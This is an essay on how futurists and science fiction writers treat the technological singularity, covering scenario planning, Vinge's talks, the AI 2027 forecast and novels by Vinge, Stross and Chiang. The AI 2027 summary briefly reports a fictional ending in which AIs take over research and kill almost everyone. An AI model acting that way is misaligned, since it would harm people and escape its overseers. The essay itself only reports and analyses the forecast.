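A futurist who has set aside ten hours for the singularity still has to decide how to use them. If her client is a hospital, telling it that an intelligence explosion has a probability of 0.1 doesn't help it picture what it would have to do during one. Futurists usually work this out through scenario planning, in which they develop several futures in similar detail, possibly including the singularity, and test the client's plan in each.

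### How futurists build a set of scenarios

Suppose a health ministry asks how many radiologists it will need in 2045. The planner fixes the decision and the date, then lists the factors that could affect the answer. Some are fairly predictable, since most of the patients of 2045 are already alive. Others are "critical uncertainties", which matter a great deal and are hard to predict. Alberta CoLab's *Cone of Plausibility*, a guide from a Canadian provincial government, has planners name two extremes for each uncertainty, such as a health service with only public funding and one with none. They then describe how each uncertainty would unfold under business as usual, in one or two other plausible futures, and in the future they would prefer.

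Another common method combines two uncertainties to get four possible worlds. For the radiologists, the uncertainties might be whether machines only assist with scans or do the whole job, and whether the law reserves diagnosis for doctors. The planner writes a short history of how each world grew out of the present, looks for a training plan that would work tolerably well in all four, and lists early signs that would show which world is arriving.

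The planner can exclude the singularity without deciding to, through her choice of extremes. If the far end of the first scale is "machines read all the scans", none of the four worlds contains an intelligence explosion, in which radiology might be a minor concern for the ministry. To include one, she would have to lengthen the scale or add a fifth world.

### Where a singularity fits in the futures cone

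Many futurists sort scenarios with a diagram called the futures cone, which starts at the present and widens with time. The best-known version is by Joseph Voros, who taught foresight at Swinburne University in Australia. His *The Futures Cone, use and history* (2017) treats every future beyond the present moment as "potential" and then defines narrower classes. For each class, the last column of the table gives an example of someone who would put an intelligence explosion there.

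| Class | Test | Who would put an explosion there |
|---|---|---|
| Preposterous | Will never happen | Someone who thinks no machine can match a mind |
| Possible | Might happen, given knowledge we don't yet have | Someone who thinks it needs a discovery nobody has made |
| Plausible | Could happen, on our present understanding | Someone who finds none of Chalmers's premises far-fetched |
| Probable | Likely to happen, usually on current trends | Someone with a credence of 0.9 |
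| Projected | The default if the past simply continues | Someone who extends recent progress in AI indefinitely |
| Preferable | Ought to happen | Someone who expects it to end disease |

The preferable class overlaps with the others, because people can want something they consider impossible. Voros treats all the classes as judgements that people make in the present and later revise. For example, people moved the Apollo 11 moon landing through most of the classes before it happened.

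People can't use Voros's futures cone to settle where the singularity belongs, but they can use it to see what they disagree about. The cone also separates the event from its aftermath. Anyone can imagine the arrival of a superhuman machine, so that event lies inside the cone. If the singularity is read as the point beyond which prediction fails, nobody can imagine life afterwards, and Voros places unimaginable futures outside the cone. A planner who accepts that reading can write a scenario that runs up to the singularity but not past it.

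Futurists also use the term "wildcard" for an event with a low probability and a very large impact. An intelligence explosion is a wildcard to someone who gives it a 2% chance, but hardly to someone who gives it a 30% chance.

### Vinge's four futures for computing

In April 2005 Vinge opened a talk to USENIX, an association of computing professionals, with advice on "defending against futurology foolishness". Vinge (2005) told his audience not to accept any trend extrapolation, however sophisticated, or any single grand projection. He advised them instead to work out several credible scenarios, watch for symptoms of each, take the opportunities they offered and perhaps prevent some of the futures. He admitted that no set of scenarios covers every surprise.

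He then offered four scenarios. Three came from asking what can happen to exponential growth, in this case the growth described by Moore's law.

| Scenario | What happens to hardware | What the world is like |
|---|---|---|
| The Machines Stop | Growth, then collapse | No computers, and so no software or programmers |
| Legacy Software Forever | Growth, then a plateau | Programmers dig through old code or reinvent it |
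| The Technological Singularity | Growth continues long enough | People create their successors |
| Ubiquitous Law Enforcement | Growth for a few more years | Software improves in a spectacular and malignant way |

The first scenario is the most useful to planners who have no interest in superhuman machines. Cheap chips go into almost everything, so an electromagnetic pulse, or anything else that disabled them all at once, could bring down a civilization. Vinge thought people ignore such a danger if they can't put a number on it and the behaviour that causes it remains more advantageous. He suggested encouraging hobbyists who build things without semiconductors. He doubted that software alone could cause a complete failure as long as people used many different kinds. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded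 thousands of flights, while machines running other systems kept working.

For the plateau, he proposed "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that software's effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of hardware power then adds the same amount of effectiveness, so a thousandfold increase in power, which takes about ten doublings, adds only ten such amounts.

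In a second talk that September, Vinge (2005) called the singularity "not at all a sure thing" and divided it into two scenarios. A soft take-off lasts years, and people may not agree on when it began. A hard take-off is over in days and gives no more warning than an avalanche. Planners would have to do all their useful work before a hard take-off, because nobody could draw up a policy during one. Vinge hoped to make a soft take-off more likely through public research on amplifying human intelligence, which might let people keep up with events. He also reported a friend's objection that machines designed from scratch might be safer to enhance than people, who carry the baggage of millions of years of bloody evolution.

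### The Age of Failed Dreams, checked in 2026

In a 2007 talk on a future without a singularity, Vinge developed the plateau scenario into the Age of Failed Dreams, in which nobody ever works out how to write the software. He also listed its symptoms, so people can now check whether they have appeared.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes a September 2025 statement that Claude Code, an AI tool that writes software, was earning over $500 million a year, after its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. The group also judged that growth in AI computing power was mostly keeping up with a scenario that had assumed enormous growth.

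| Symptom in 2007 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Writing software remains a job for software engineers | Partly: engineers remain, but AI writes much of the code |
| Projects that exploit better hardware fail ever more spectacularly | No: training large neural networks has worked |
| Some failures are so deep that walking away is the only option | Yes, though this was already happening in 2007 |
| Fully automatic systems cause disasters | Partly |
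| Demand for advanced hardware falls, so makers slow down | No: demand has soared |
| Huge databases exist, but no software can exploit them | No: language models learn from much of the internet's text |

The abandoned projects are weak evidence for Vinge's scenario. He could already cite failures at the FBI, the American tax service and air traffic control. In 2012 the US Air Force cancelled a logistics system after spending about $1 billion, but the system was meant to manage supplies, which did not require the newest chips.

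His example of a disaster was a bug that sends a dozen aircraft to the same point in the sky. That hasn't happened. The nearest case is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic controls pushed the nose down because of bad readings from a single sensor. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators grounded the aircraft until Boeing changed the software, and nobody gave up on automation.

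AI tools have not helped every programmer, either. The AI Futures Project cites a randomized trial by METR in which experienced developers took longer to complete tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Even so, the scenario's central claim, that nobody would find a use for better hardware, was wrong.

This makes a singularity more probable, but not by much. Suppose a planner in 2007 gave 0.3 to a singularity, 0.3 to the Age of Failed Dreams and 0.4 to everything else. If she now rules out the Age of Failed Dreams and scales up the other two, the singularity gets 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The other 0.57 still belongs to futures without a singularity, including those in which software keeps improving but there is no intelligence explosion.

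Vinge's three longer histories followed from the Age of Failed Dreams. He drew them on a graph that plots the power of humanity's largest machines against its population, which let him fit fifty thousand years of the past and fifty thousand of the future on one diagram. In A Return to MADness, environmental stress drives nations back to the policy of mutually assured destruction. War on one "bad afternoon" returns people to the Stone Age, and they slowly die out. In The Golden Age, education and good communication let the population settle peacefully at about three billion, and healthy people who expect to live for centuries take a personal interest in the distant future. In The Wheel of Time, civilizations repeatedly fall and recover, and the heroes are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who retrieve lost techniques.

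He considered the Wheel much more plausible than the Golden Age. He also complained that we can't estimate such risks well because we have only one civilization to observe, as if doctors had to learn about diet from a single patient. He proposed self-sufficient settlements in space, which could survive a disaster on Earth and give humanity more histories to compare. He thought they would probably matter in a singularity too. Scenario planners look for proposals like this, which make sense in several futures.

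### How other futurists handled it

At the Singularity Summit in September 2007, the American scenario planner Jamais Cascio told an audience of enthusiasts that scenarios "are not predictions, they're provocations", according to the text published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He took four worlds from a report on virtual reality and related technologies that he had written with John Smart and Jerry Paffendorf. Two scales distinguish the worlds. One runs from tools that augment the real world to tools that simulate one, and the other from technology about the self to technology about the surroundings.

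| | About the self | About the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Virtual worlds, where people live through avatars | Mirror worlds, detailed models of the real one |
| Augmentation | Lifelogging, which records everything a person does | Augmented reality, which adds information to what people see |

Cascio argued that each of his four worlds would work better with an intelligent helper. A lifelogging helper, for instance, would index a person's memories, and to do that well it might have to learn to think like that person. Any of these helpers could in time become a self-aware machine that modifies itself, so he presented the worlds as four pathways to a singularity. The people who built the first such machines would also build in their biases, often without noticing.

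All four of Cascio's pathways can end in a singularity, so an audience that used them would never have to plan for a world without one. Vinge's set didn't have this gap. Cascio's pathways do show that ordinary choices about cameras and maps might shape how a singularity turned out. By 2012, Cascio's complaints about singularity talk included its lack of human agency and its assumption that machines will be perfect, according to Danaylov's interview notes in *Jamais Cascio on the Singularity* (2012).

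A year before the Summit, the magazine The Futurist published a symposium instead. In *The Singularity and Human Destiny*, its assistant editor, Tucker, introduced an article by Kurzweil and four commentaries. Smart thought Kurzweil too optimistic about biology, because bodies are slow and hard to redesign, but agreed that people can predict many trends in computing. The engineer J. Storrs Hall thought Kurzweil too cautious. Kurzweil expected the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology a few years before human-level AI, but Hall thought AI would come well before nanotechnology let anyone scan a brain neuron by neuron. Hall was right that AI didn't have to wait for such scans, since machines now converse fluently and nobody has scanned a human brain that way.

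Damien Broderick worried that machines able to make anything cheaply would end poverty but leave well-fed young men with nothing to do except fight each other. The social scientist Richard Eckersley asked why anyone would want Kurzweil's future. In his surveys, a fifth to a quarter of young people believed in technical fixes of this sort, and about three-quarters thought science and technology were alienating people from each other and from nature.

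Kurzweil replied that life two centuries ago was short and miserable, and that the deaths of Mozart at 35 and Schubert at 31 were typical. They weren't typical, because low life expectancy at birth mostly reflected the deaths of children, and people who reached adulthood could often expect to live into their fifties. His reply also missed the point, since someone can be grateful for antibiotics without wanting to merge with a machine. In Voros's terms, Hall and Smart were arguing about which future is probable, and Eckersley about which is preferable.

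In August 2011 some futurists stopped arguing about the singularity and started joking about it. *Grumpy, Happy Collaboration*, a post from the Institute for the Future (IFTF) in California, describes how the researcher Noah Raford circulated an open set of slides called "The Singularity is Boring". Cascio, Wendy Schultz and others added alternatives, including the Crapularity and a Zizekularity in which the philosopher Slavoj Žižek is right about everything. There were soon almost 70 slides. The post attributes messianic zeal to singularity advocates, with the caveat that this is a broad generalization. According to the post, the jokes grew out of futurists' frustration that what the popular media call futurism bears no resemblance to their own work. The slides follow the rule of never settling for one future, but clients could not use a joke scenario like the Crapularity to test a plan.

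Karl Schroeder described that work the same summer in *After Prediction*, where he calls foresight both a way of minimizing surprise and a way of designing the future. He argues that nobody can predict the future, and that insurers look at trends and probabilities rather than trying to predict how you will die. He also claims that nobody's predictions are more reliable than anybody else's. That goes too far, because Tetlock found that some people forecast consistently better than others, and an insurer whose probabilities were no better than guesses would soon go bankrupt.

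Foresight changed what Schroeder wanted from his fiction. He had set most of his stories thousands of years ahead, partly because near-future stories go out of date so quickly. But if a story is meant to encourage readers to do something, it doesn't matter whether events overtake it. He noticed that people demand a justification for a rosy future, though nobody asks for your credentials when you predict doom. He therefore planned to write near-future novels that give readers something to aim for.

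### A single path in detail: AI 2027

Some forecasters instead put nearly all their effort into one story. The best-known example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025), follows a fictional company called OpenBrain month by month. By early 2026, OpenBrain's AI makes its research on algorithms 50 per cent faster. In 2027 China steals one of OpenBrain's models, AIs take over the company's research, and an intelligence explosion produces superhuman AI by the end of the year. A committee then has to decide whether to slow down. If it votes to race on, the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030, but if it votes to slow down, the company manages to make its AI safe.

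The introduction calls the story a "best guess", gives its goal as "predictive accuracy" and says it is not a recommendation. It also warns that the forecast is much less certain after 2026, and that progress from research assistant to superhuman machine could be up to five times faster or slower. A scenario is usually defined as a future that is possible but not predicted, so the story is a forecast rather than a scenario.

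Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of his podcast AXRP, asked one of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, how likely the story was meant to be. Lifland answered that they had made it as plausible as they could at that level of detail. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely. If a story contains ten independent details, each with a probability of 0.8, the chance that all ten are right is about 0.11. Lifland put the probability of the particular goals they gave the machines at perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

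Choosing the most likely event for every month would make a scenario too uneventful. Lifland imagined a 3 per cent chance each month of something very strange. In any given month, the most likely outcome is that nothing strange happens, but the chance of three years without anything strange is 0.97 to the 36th power, or about a third. He thought the scenario he co-wrote was probably too uneventful.

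They wrote the second ending partly to avoid seeming too confident. They had also tried to write a good ending in which making AI safe takes much longer than a few months, but could not come up with realistic politics for it. Writing a scenario in detail can reveal this kind of difficulty, which a one-line scenario called "the world slows down" would have hidden.

Many readers missed the uncertainty in *AI 2027*'s forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes the Guardian, the Daily Mirror and others for implying that the forecasters had been confident about 2027. The forecasters thought 2027 was the most likely year, which differs from the median, the date by which they gave the event a probability of one half. Suppose a forecaster gives 2026 a probability of 0.05, 2027 0.15, 2028 0.12, 2029 0.10 and 2030 0.08, and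 spreads the rest thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the total probability reaches one half only at the end of 2030. When *AI 2027* came out, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for general AI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, their medians had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035, respectively.

Other readers understood the genre better. *My AI Predictions for 2027* took the story as a set of predictions, called them "way off" and registered rival ones, including that AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself by the end of 2027. The story's introduction had invited this kind of response. The forecasters share the blame for the confident headlines, because they put a year in the title. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who rewrote the story to make it more engaging, suggested treating it as an "80th percentile fast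 scenario". That implies about a one-in-five chance of things moving so quickly, and the forecasters should have said so on the first page.

In early 2026 the forecasters graded their predictions for 2025 and concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they expected. They had put their fictional company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real leader was at most two months ahead. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised the overall pace to between 70 and 90 per cent.

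They deserve credit for publishing the grades, but they had to make choices that affected the result. Seven of the fifteen measurable predictions were about computing power, so they averaged by category to keep that subject from dominating. The median of the individual predictions would have been 84 per cent. A larger limitation is that all the graded predictions concern the part of the story before the explosion, which mostly extends existing trends. Someone who doubts that machines will take over AI research could have made nearly the same predictions for 2025.

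The events set for January 2027 were 21 months away at publication. If progress stayed at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, they would take about 32 months (21/0.65) and fall in December 2027. The forecasters expect a further delay because growth in computing power and staff will slow. A planner can revise a story this way only if it includes dates, which is the best argument for making one so specific.

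### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about people can change the outcome, because people can read it and respond. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its customers hear that it will and rush to withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Moore's law was partly self-fulfilling too, since chip makers used it to set targets that they expected their rivals to meet. A warning can instead prevent the disaster it predicts.

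Suppose a futurist publishes a probability p that a dangerous AI project will go ahead, and officials respond with more caution the higher p is. The true probability after publication might be 0.4 − 0.3p. If she publishes 0.4, her private estimate before anyone reacts, the true figure falls to 0.28 and she has misinformed people. The accurate figure to publish is the one that remains true once people have read it:

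p = 0.4 − 0.3p, and therefore p = 0.4/1.3 ≈ 0.31.

Sometimes more than one forecast would be accurate, because publishing a forecast can affect the outcome. If a forecaster gives a race between two governments a probability of 0.1, neither reacts, and the true probability may stay at 0.1. If she says 0.8, each may start racing because it expects the other to, and the true probability may rise to 0.8. Both forecasts would be accurate, so she can't choose between them on accuracy alone and has to consider which outcome she would be helping to bring about.

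*AI 2027* may have had an effect of this kind. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* argues that, whatever the scenario's intention, people broadly took it as a recommendation, and as a cautionary tale about competition with China more than about unsafe AI. The response cites an interview in which Vice President JD Vance indicated that he had read *AI 2027*. A government that learned from it mainly that China would steal American models might run the race that ends badly in the story. Nobody has shown that *AI 2027* changed any decision, but a scenario could have such an effect even if its writer says she isn't recommending anything.

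### What a futurist who takes sides owes her clients

Nobody needs a licence to work as a futurist, so a code of ethics binds only those who join the body that issues it. Better-established professions that sell forecasts offer a guide. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, requires its members to distinguish fact from opinion in their analyses and to disclose conflicts of interest. A futurist who campaigns for or against a singularity could follow the same two rules by telling clients what she campaigns for and who pays her, and by distinguishing the future she wants from the one she expects.

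These rules allow advocacy. Cascio told his audience that if the singularity was as likely and as transformative as many of them believed, it would be "profoundly unethical" to bring it about without involving everybody it affected. He said openly that he was advocating a position, and he admitted that opening the software to everyone carried risks.

Exaggeration in a good cause is harder to resist. A futurist who gives an intelligence explosion a probability of 0.05 may think that publishing 0.3 would frighten a complacent government into passing a useful law. She should still publish 0.05 and argue that the stakes justify the law even at that probability. Otherwise she makes the decision for the government while it thinks she is informing it, and she leads other clients to spend too much on the same danger. Schroeder's aspirational novels don't raise this problem, because readers know that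 novelists choose their endings.

### Whether a list without probabilities is a way of avoiding commitment

A futurist who presents four scenarios without probabilities can never be wrong, because one of the four will resemble whatever happens. Critics can fairly call this evasive, especially when the futurist has a private estimate.

Voros stopped using the class of "predicted" futures because it obscured the openness that the futures cone was meant to encourage. In a comment on Voros's essay, John Verdon objected to the "probable" class too, arguing that probabilities make sense only if we know all the possible outcomes in advance, as we do with a die. Verdon thought managers like consultants who invent probabilities because the numbers make the managers feel confident.

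Verdon is right about the managers, but his argument would also rule out insuring a new kind of ship. An insurer doesn't know every way the ship could sink, and she allows for that in the premium. A futurist can likewise add "none of these" to the list of scenarios and give it a generous share of the probability.

A better defence is that some decisions don't need probabilities because one option does well in every scenario, but most decisions have no such option. Suppose a hospital can buy a computer system to last twenty years or rent one and replace it as needed. The table gives the total cost in millions of pounds.

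| | Ordinary progress | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | 6 | 20 |
| Rent | 10 | 12 |

One popular rule for choosing without probabilities is to minimize the worst regret, meaning the difference between what you paid and the least you could have paid. Buying risks a regret of £8 million if the explosion comes, and renting risks a regret of £4 million if it doesn't, so under this rule you rent. You would rent even if the probability of the explosion were one in a billion. With a probability of p, buying costs 6 + 14p on average and renting costs 10 + 2p, in millions of pounds, so buying is cheaper on average whenever p is below a third. If p is 0.02, a hospital that followed the rule would pay nearly £4 million more on average than if it bought.

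If the futurist had left the explosion off her list, the same rule would have favoured buying. Her choice of scenarios therefore made the decision she thought she was leaving to the client. An author who lists scenarios without probabilities is still committing herself, but readers can't see to what.

She can keep most of the openness Voros wanted by leaving probabilities until the afternoon. The hospital's managers can spend the morning discussing the scenarios, so that nobody dismisses the strange ones too soon. After lunch she gives her own rough probabilities, including one for "none of these", and asks the managers for theirs. She also gives each scenario a sign to watch for and a date, as Vinge did with his symptoms, so that they know when to revise their probabilities.

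## Writing fiction when the future is said to be unknowable

A planner who can't imagine life after superhuman machines can end her scenario when they arrive, but a novelist who sets a story later has to describe that life, which Vernor Vinge thought no novelist could honestly do.

### The wall across the future

Vinge was writing about the authors of "hard" science fiction, who had once been able to place their wildest ideas millions of years ahead. By 1993, Vinge wrote, they felt "an opaque wall across the future", because careful extrapolation led to the unknowable, and soon. Galactic empires might once have seemed a subject for posthuman beings, and he now thought the same of empires that covered a few planets. His argument runs roughly like this:

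1. A hard science fiction writer extrapolates honestly from present science and technology.
2. Honest extrapolation leads to superhuman minds within a few decades.
3. From then on, those minds settle what happens.
4. A human writer cannot portray a mind far above her own.
5. So she cannot write honest hard science fiction about anything more than a few decades ahead.

Whether the claim about portrayal holds depends on the kind of mind the novelist is trying to portray. Vinge called a mind "weakly superhuman" if it thinks as we do but much faster. A strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours roughly as ours differs from a dog's, and he thought it the better guide to life after a singularity. He foresaw trouble even in stories with happy endings. A person who lived for thousands of years without growing would come to resemble a tape loop, and one who kept growing might lose all fellow-feeling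 with the person she had been. A novelist would therefore struggle to keep such a character both interesting and recognizable.

The worry reached a wider public in 2004 through Popular Science. In *Is Science Fiction About to Go Blind?*, Worth reported that recent science fiction was mostly fantasy, alternate history, or space adventures set in the year 12,000 that skipped over how their civilizations had developed from ours. Charles Stross, one of the few writers still trying to imagine the next few decades, told him, "We're staring into a fogbank". Worth also cited the anthropologist Judith Berman, who had surveyed stories from 1999 and found many of them nostalgic and wary of new technology.

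This doesn't show that Vinge's wall was to blame. Publishers may have printed stories about elves because they sold well, and nostalgic writers may never have heard of the singularity. Stross himself was finishing *Accelerando*, which covers the decades that Vinge said nobody could write about.

Stross also found the near future difficult for other reasons. In 2013 he gave up on a third novel in a near-future series because events kept overtaking the plot. Twenty years after *Accelerando*, he told the news agency AFP, in an interview carried by Black Belt News Network, that he was "fleeing screaming from writing about the near future". This time he cited climate change and the closeness of technology billionaires to the Trump administration, neither of which has anything to do with superhuman minds. Vinge's wall would stop even a novelist who could publish overnight, whereas fast-moving news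 is a problem for any near-future novelist because a novel takes a year or more to write and publish.

Some writers found the singularity hard to avoid. In The Mumpsimus' *The Singularity Trap* (2008), the novelist Sue Lange complained that everything she did, including horse riding and tending an orchard, now seemed to relate to it somehow. Vinge said in a 2012 lecture that, whether or not the singularity ever happens, it had affected novelists before any other profession, because some of their readers consider it very likely and object to a supposedly realistic future without one.

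### Where the argument can fail

The novelist Jo Walton denied that superhuman minds are coming. Writing for Reactor (2008), she recalled reading Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* in 1987 and thinking the singularity a terrific idea for a story. She was then astonished to read in the afterword that he believed in it. She compared him to someone in 1950 who notices that top speeds have risen from twenty miles an hour to supersonic in a century, and concludes that people will travel faster than light by 1983. But jets in 2008 were barely faster than in 1950. She argued that technologies improve until they reach a plateau, and then people invent something else.

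Her example shows that a trend can stop, but she also claimed that computers were only incrementally better in 2008 than in 1987. Their chips had improved more than a thousandfold, at one doubling every two years. She could answer that nobody's computer felt a thousand times better to use, which is close to what Vinge said about software in his plateau scenario. Even so, the evidence then did not justify saying "not going to happen", and computers can now do much that they could not do in 2008.

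Walton didn't need to be so certain, because a novelist needs only one believable future. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion before 2100 a probability of 0.36 still gives 0.64 to futures without one, and can honestly set novels about Mars in those futures. Vinge's wall is a problem only for writers who are nearly certain of the singularity, or whose readers are.

Walton thought that writers' caution about the singularity was harming the genre. Ursula Le Guin invented the Gethenians, who have a gender only once a month, and nobody concluded that writers must stop writing about species with ordinary genders. Yet writers now seemed afraid to write the books Walton liked best, with aliens, spaceships and technology better than ours but still comprehensible. When she asked her blog's readers for more books of this kind, they suggested only one that she wasn't already reading. Their response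 is thin evidence of a shortage, and she allowed that any shortage might be a matter of fashion.

Robert Charles Wilson, another novelist, questioned whether superhuman minds would settle everything. io9's *Can You Still Write Science Fiction Set In The Future?*, a report on a convention panel, quotes him as asking, "How would the Singularity work in Darfur?" New technology reaches some places long before others, so a writer could set a human story somewhere the machines had not yet reached. This would work if the take-off lasted decades, but a take-off that finished in a hundred hours would probably reach Darfur the same week.

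The panel also discussed a popular analogy for how little we would understand after a singularity. Socrates would more or less grasp what was going on at a science fiction convention, but a goldfish would not, and we would be the goldfish. Walton pointed out that Socrates was exceptional and that a random ancient Greek might be quite lost. If she is right, ordinary people have already crossed one very large gap in understanding, and historical novelists regularly write about people on the other side of it. But a Greek, unlike a goldfish, could learn about conventions if somebody explained them.

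Kim Stanley Robinson, who wrote a trilogy about settling Mars, denied that a science fiction writer's job is to extrapolate the future. In Scientific American's *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future*, he joked that a futurist charges $10,000 to say what will happen, whereas a science fiction writer charges $10 to say, "This could happen". He also thought that stories about the future are metaphors for how the present feels. On his reading, the superhuman machine stands for science, which produces knowledge that no individual could find alone, and people who fear the machine fear that science and technology have escaped human control. Stross made a similar point in December 2025, when he said in the Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Charles Stross* that all science fiction reflects its author's view of the reality they live in.

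If the machine is a metaphor for something we already live with, a novelist can write about it without knowing how a superhuman mind works. But Robinson also uses evidence to rule out futures. He thinks people will never travel to the stars, partly because of cosmic radiation and partly because our bodies depend on microbes from Earth, and his rule is that what can't happen won't happen. He can't consistently apply that standard to starships and treat superhuman machines as only a metaphor. He says that the singularity, as a prediction, ignores many realities of the brain and of computers, but he doesn't explain which ones.

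The remaining weak point is the claim that nobody can portray a mind cleverer than their own, since novelists often do. Arthur Conan Doyle could spend a week inventing a deduction that Sherlock Holmes makes at a glance. The same method works for a weakly superhuman machine. If it thinks a million times as fast as a person, a novelist who works on its reply for three months without sleeping has as much thinking time as the machine has in eight seconds.

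Extra time doesn't help an author write a strongly superhuman mind, just as a dog with three months to spare still couldn't write Holmes's lines. The author can portray such a mind only partially, through what it makes and what it does to people. In *Terrible Angels*, Broderick (2012) gives a reason to think that even this might be guesswork. He imagines technical progress as a series of S-shaped curves, each taking over as the last one flattens, until people have no pattern to base expectations on and are left with "opacity". Nobody could then foresee a future Chernobyl, so writers of cautionary tales would have nothing definite to warn about.

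An author who cannot infer what a superhuman mind would do can still invent it. She can choose one possible effect of such a mind, work out its consequences for a few characters and keep the rules consistent. The result will satisfy readers who want a game of make-believe but disappoint those who want to know what is likely. Such fiction is also hard to write well. *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow*, a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, expresses surprise at how few stories in an anthology about the singularity conveyed any of its ultimate strangeness.

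The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, argued that the singularity was the industrial revolution and was over by the end of 1918. In his account, technology had grown exponentially and unpredictably, daily life had changed beyond recognition, and people had built "vast, inhuman" systems for processing information, namely markets and bureaucracies. His argument implies that writers have been working after the singularity for a century. Novelists also wrote about these changes as they happened, and Dickens could write about a clerk without understanding the whole of Victorian government.

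Shalizi introduced this as a half-crank notion, and it fits the accelerating-change and unpredictability readings much better than it fits an intelligence explosion. A reader can understand each person in a bureaucracy, while the parts of a superhuman machine might be nothing like people. But Vinge expected such a mind to be a society of smaller minds, some of them "very humanlike" though alarmingly single-minded. If so, a novelist could write about one of these smaller minds the way Dickens wrote about the clerk.

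### Six ways of writing about it anyway

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* describes several ways writers avoid showing superhuman minds directly. For example, they can end the story before the take-off, show the effect on animals, or follow someone the change has passed by. Each has a drawback, and the best-known works use quite different devices.

A writer can leave the singularity offstage, as Vinge does in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). A handful of people come out of suspended animation fifty million years from now and find that the rest of humanity has gone. Somebody then murders one of the survivors' leaders, which, as Stephens (2015) points out in *The Technological Singularity*, gives readers two mysteries. The characters propose nuclear war, ecological collapse and aliens as explanations for the disappearance. One of them argues that by 2200 people could raise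 their own intelligence, and that they soon had aims nobody in the group could understand. The detective solves the murder, but nobody learns where humanity went. The drawback of this approach is that Vinge never shows his most interesting event. The book still works, even for sceptics such as Walton, who rereads it for the journal of a woman left alone on the far-future Earth.

**Blocking the singularity with invented physics.** In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge made it possible to write about galactic civilizations again by changing the laws of nature. How fast anything can think or travel depends on its distance from the centre of the galaxy. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where nothing travels faster than light and no machine can become superhuman. Further out is the Beyond, with faster-than-light ships and cleverer machines, and past that is the Transcend, where godlike Powers live.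 People trade and fight in the Beyond, close enough to the Powers to fear them. Vinge portrays one Power only partially, mainly through a man it has assembled from old remains and uses as its agent.

Vinge gives up honest extrapolation here to keep everything else. Nobody thinks the galaxy has such zones, but he sticks to the rule once he has stated it. Reason's *Political Intelligence* describes how he based another plot on the same rule in the sequel, *The Children of the Sky*, where an alien civilization has to hurry through the stages of technical development to defend itself against a superhuman enemy.

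Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) tracks three generations of one family through the singularity, following it until the characters fall behind. As Worth explains, Stross measures its progress by comparing the thinking power of each day's newborn babies with that of each day's new microprocessors. The ratio is nearly one to one by the second chapter. By the fourth, processors have 10,000 times the computing power of humanity. Amber, from the family's second generation, leads a crew that crosses interstellar space as software in a ship the size of a drinks can. Three of the crew argue in a simulated bar about whether the singularity has happened. One says it happened four years ago, another says 2016, and a third, who has no body, thinks the idea is silly.

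Later the machines take the inner planets apart for material to compute with, and run an economy that nobody still recognizably human can take part in. The characters flee, and readers see the rest from a distance. This method lets Stross extrapolate from real research for as long as the research lasts. The first uploaded minds in the book are lobsters, because he had read about scientists in San Diego who built an electronic copy of 14 neurons from a spiny lobster's nervous system. Understanding those neurons took 25 years and copying them took two more, and a human brain has about seven billion times as many. Henry Abarbanel, a physicist on the project, told Worth that science fiction writers are supposed to make leaps of that size.

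**Comedy.** In *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012), by Stross and Cory Doctorow, most people have left Earth to live as software, and the resulting cloud of minds keeps sending designs for disruptive inventions back to Earth. Juries of ordinary citizens decide which ones to allow. The hero, Huw, is a juror who hates technology. Readers can laugh at how people respond to the minds in the cloud without understanding the minds themselves. But presenting the minds as a nuisance makes them less awe-inspiring and less frightening.

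**Staying with the people left behind.** *Catching crumbs from the table* (Chiang, 2000) takes the form of an editorial in a scientific journal, and first appeared in a real one, *Nature*. In the story, gene therapy before birth has produced "metahumans", who do all the important science and share it by direct transfer between brains. The editors open by noting that nobody has sent them original research for 25 years. Human scientists now try to interpret what metahumans have discovered or made.

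Parents who choose the therapy can let their child join metahuman culture and become incomprehensible to them, or keep the child out of it. Chiang compares the second choice to the upbringing of Kaspar Hauser, a German boy who said he had grown up alone in a dark cell. Hardly any parents choose the therapy now, so human culture will probably last. The study guide SuperSummary quotes a reminder that the people who invented the technology behind metahumans "were no smarter than we". No metahuman appears in the story. The story depends on the metahumans leaving everyone else in peace, an assumption Chiang never defends.

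In 2004 the novelist Geoff Ryman and other writers wrote a manifesto for what they called Mundane science fiction. They rejected faster-than-light travel, alien visits and trips to parallel universes as wishful thinking, and worried that dreams of abundant new worlds encourage people to waste this one. They wanted stories about the most likely future, in which we have only ourselves and this planet.

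The manifesto is aimed mainly at starships and aliens rather than superhuman machines, and its principle that writers should stick to what is likely doesn't settle whether to include a singularity. A writer with Vinge's beliefs would have to include one, while a writer with Walton's would have to leave it out. The manifesto also bans the aliens and starships Walton wanted back, so it would be little help to her.

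The next table compares what each approach requires an author to believe with what writers who use it have said in their own voices. Chiang's view comes from a 2021 essay he wrote for the New Yorker.

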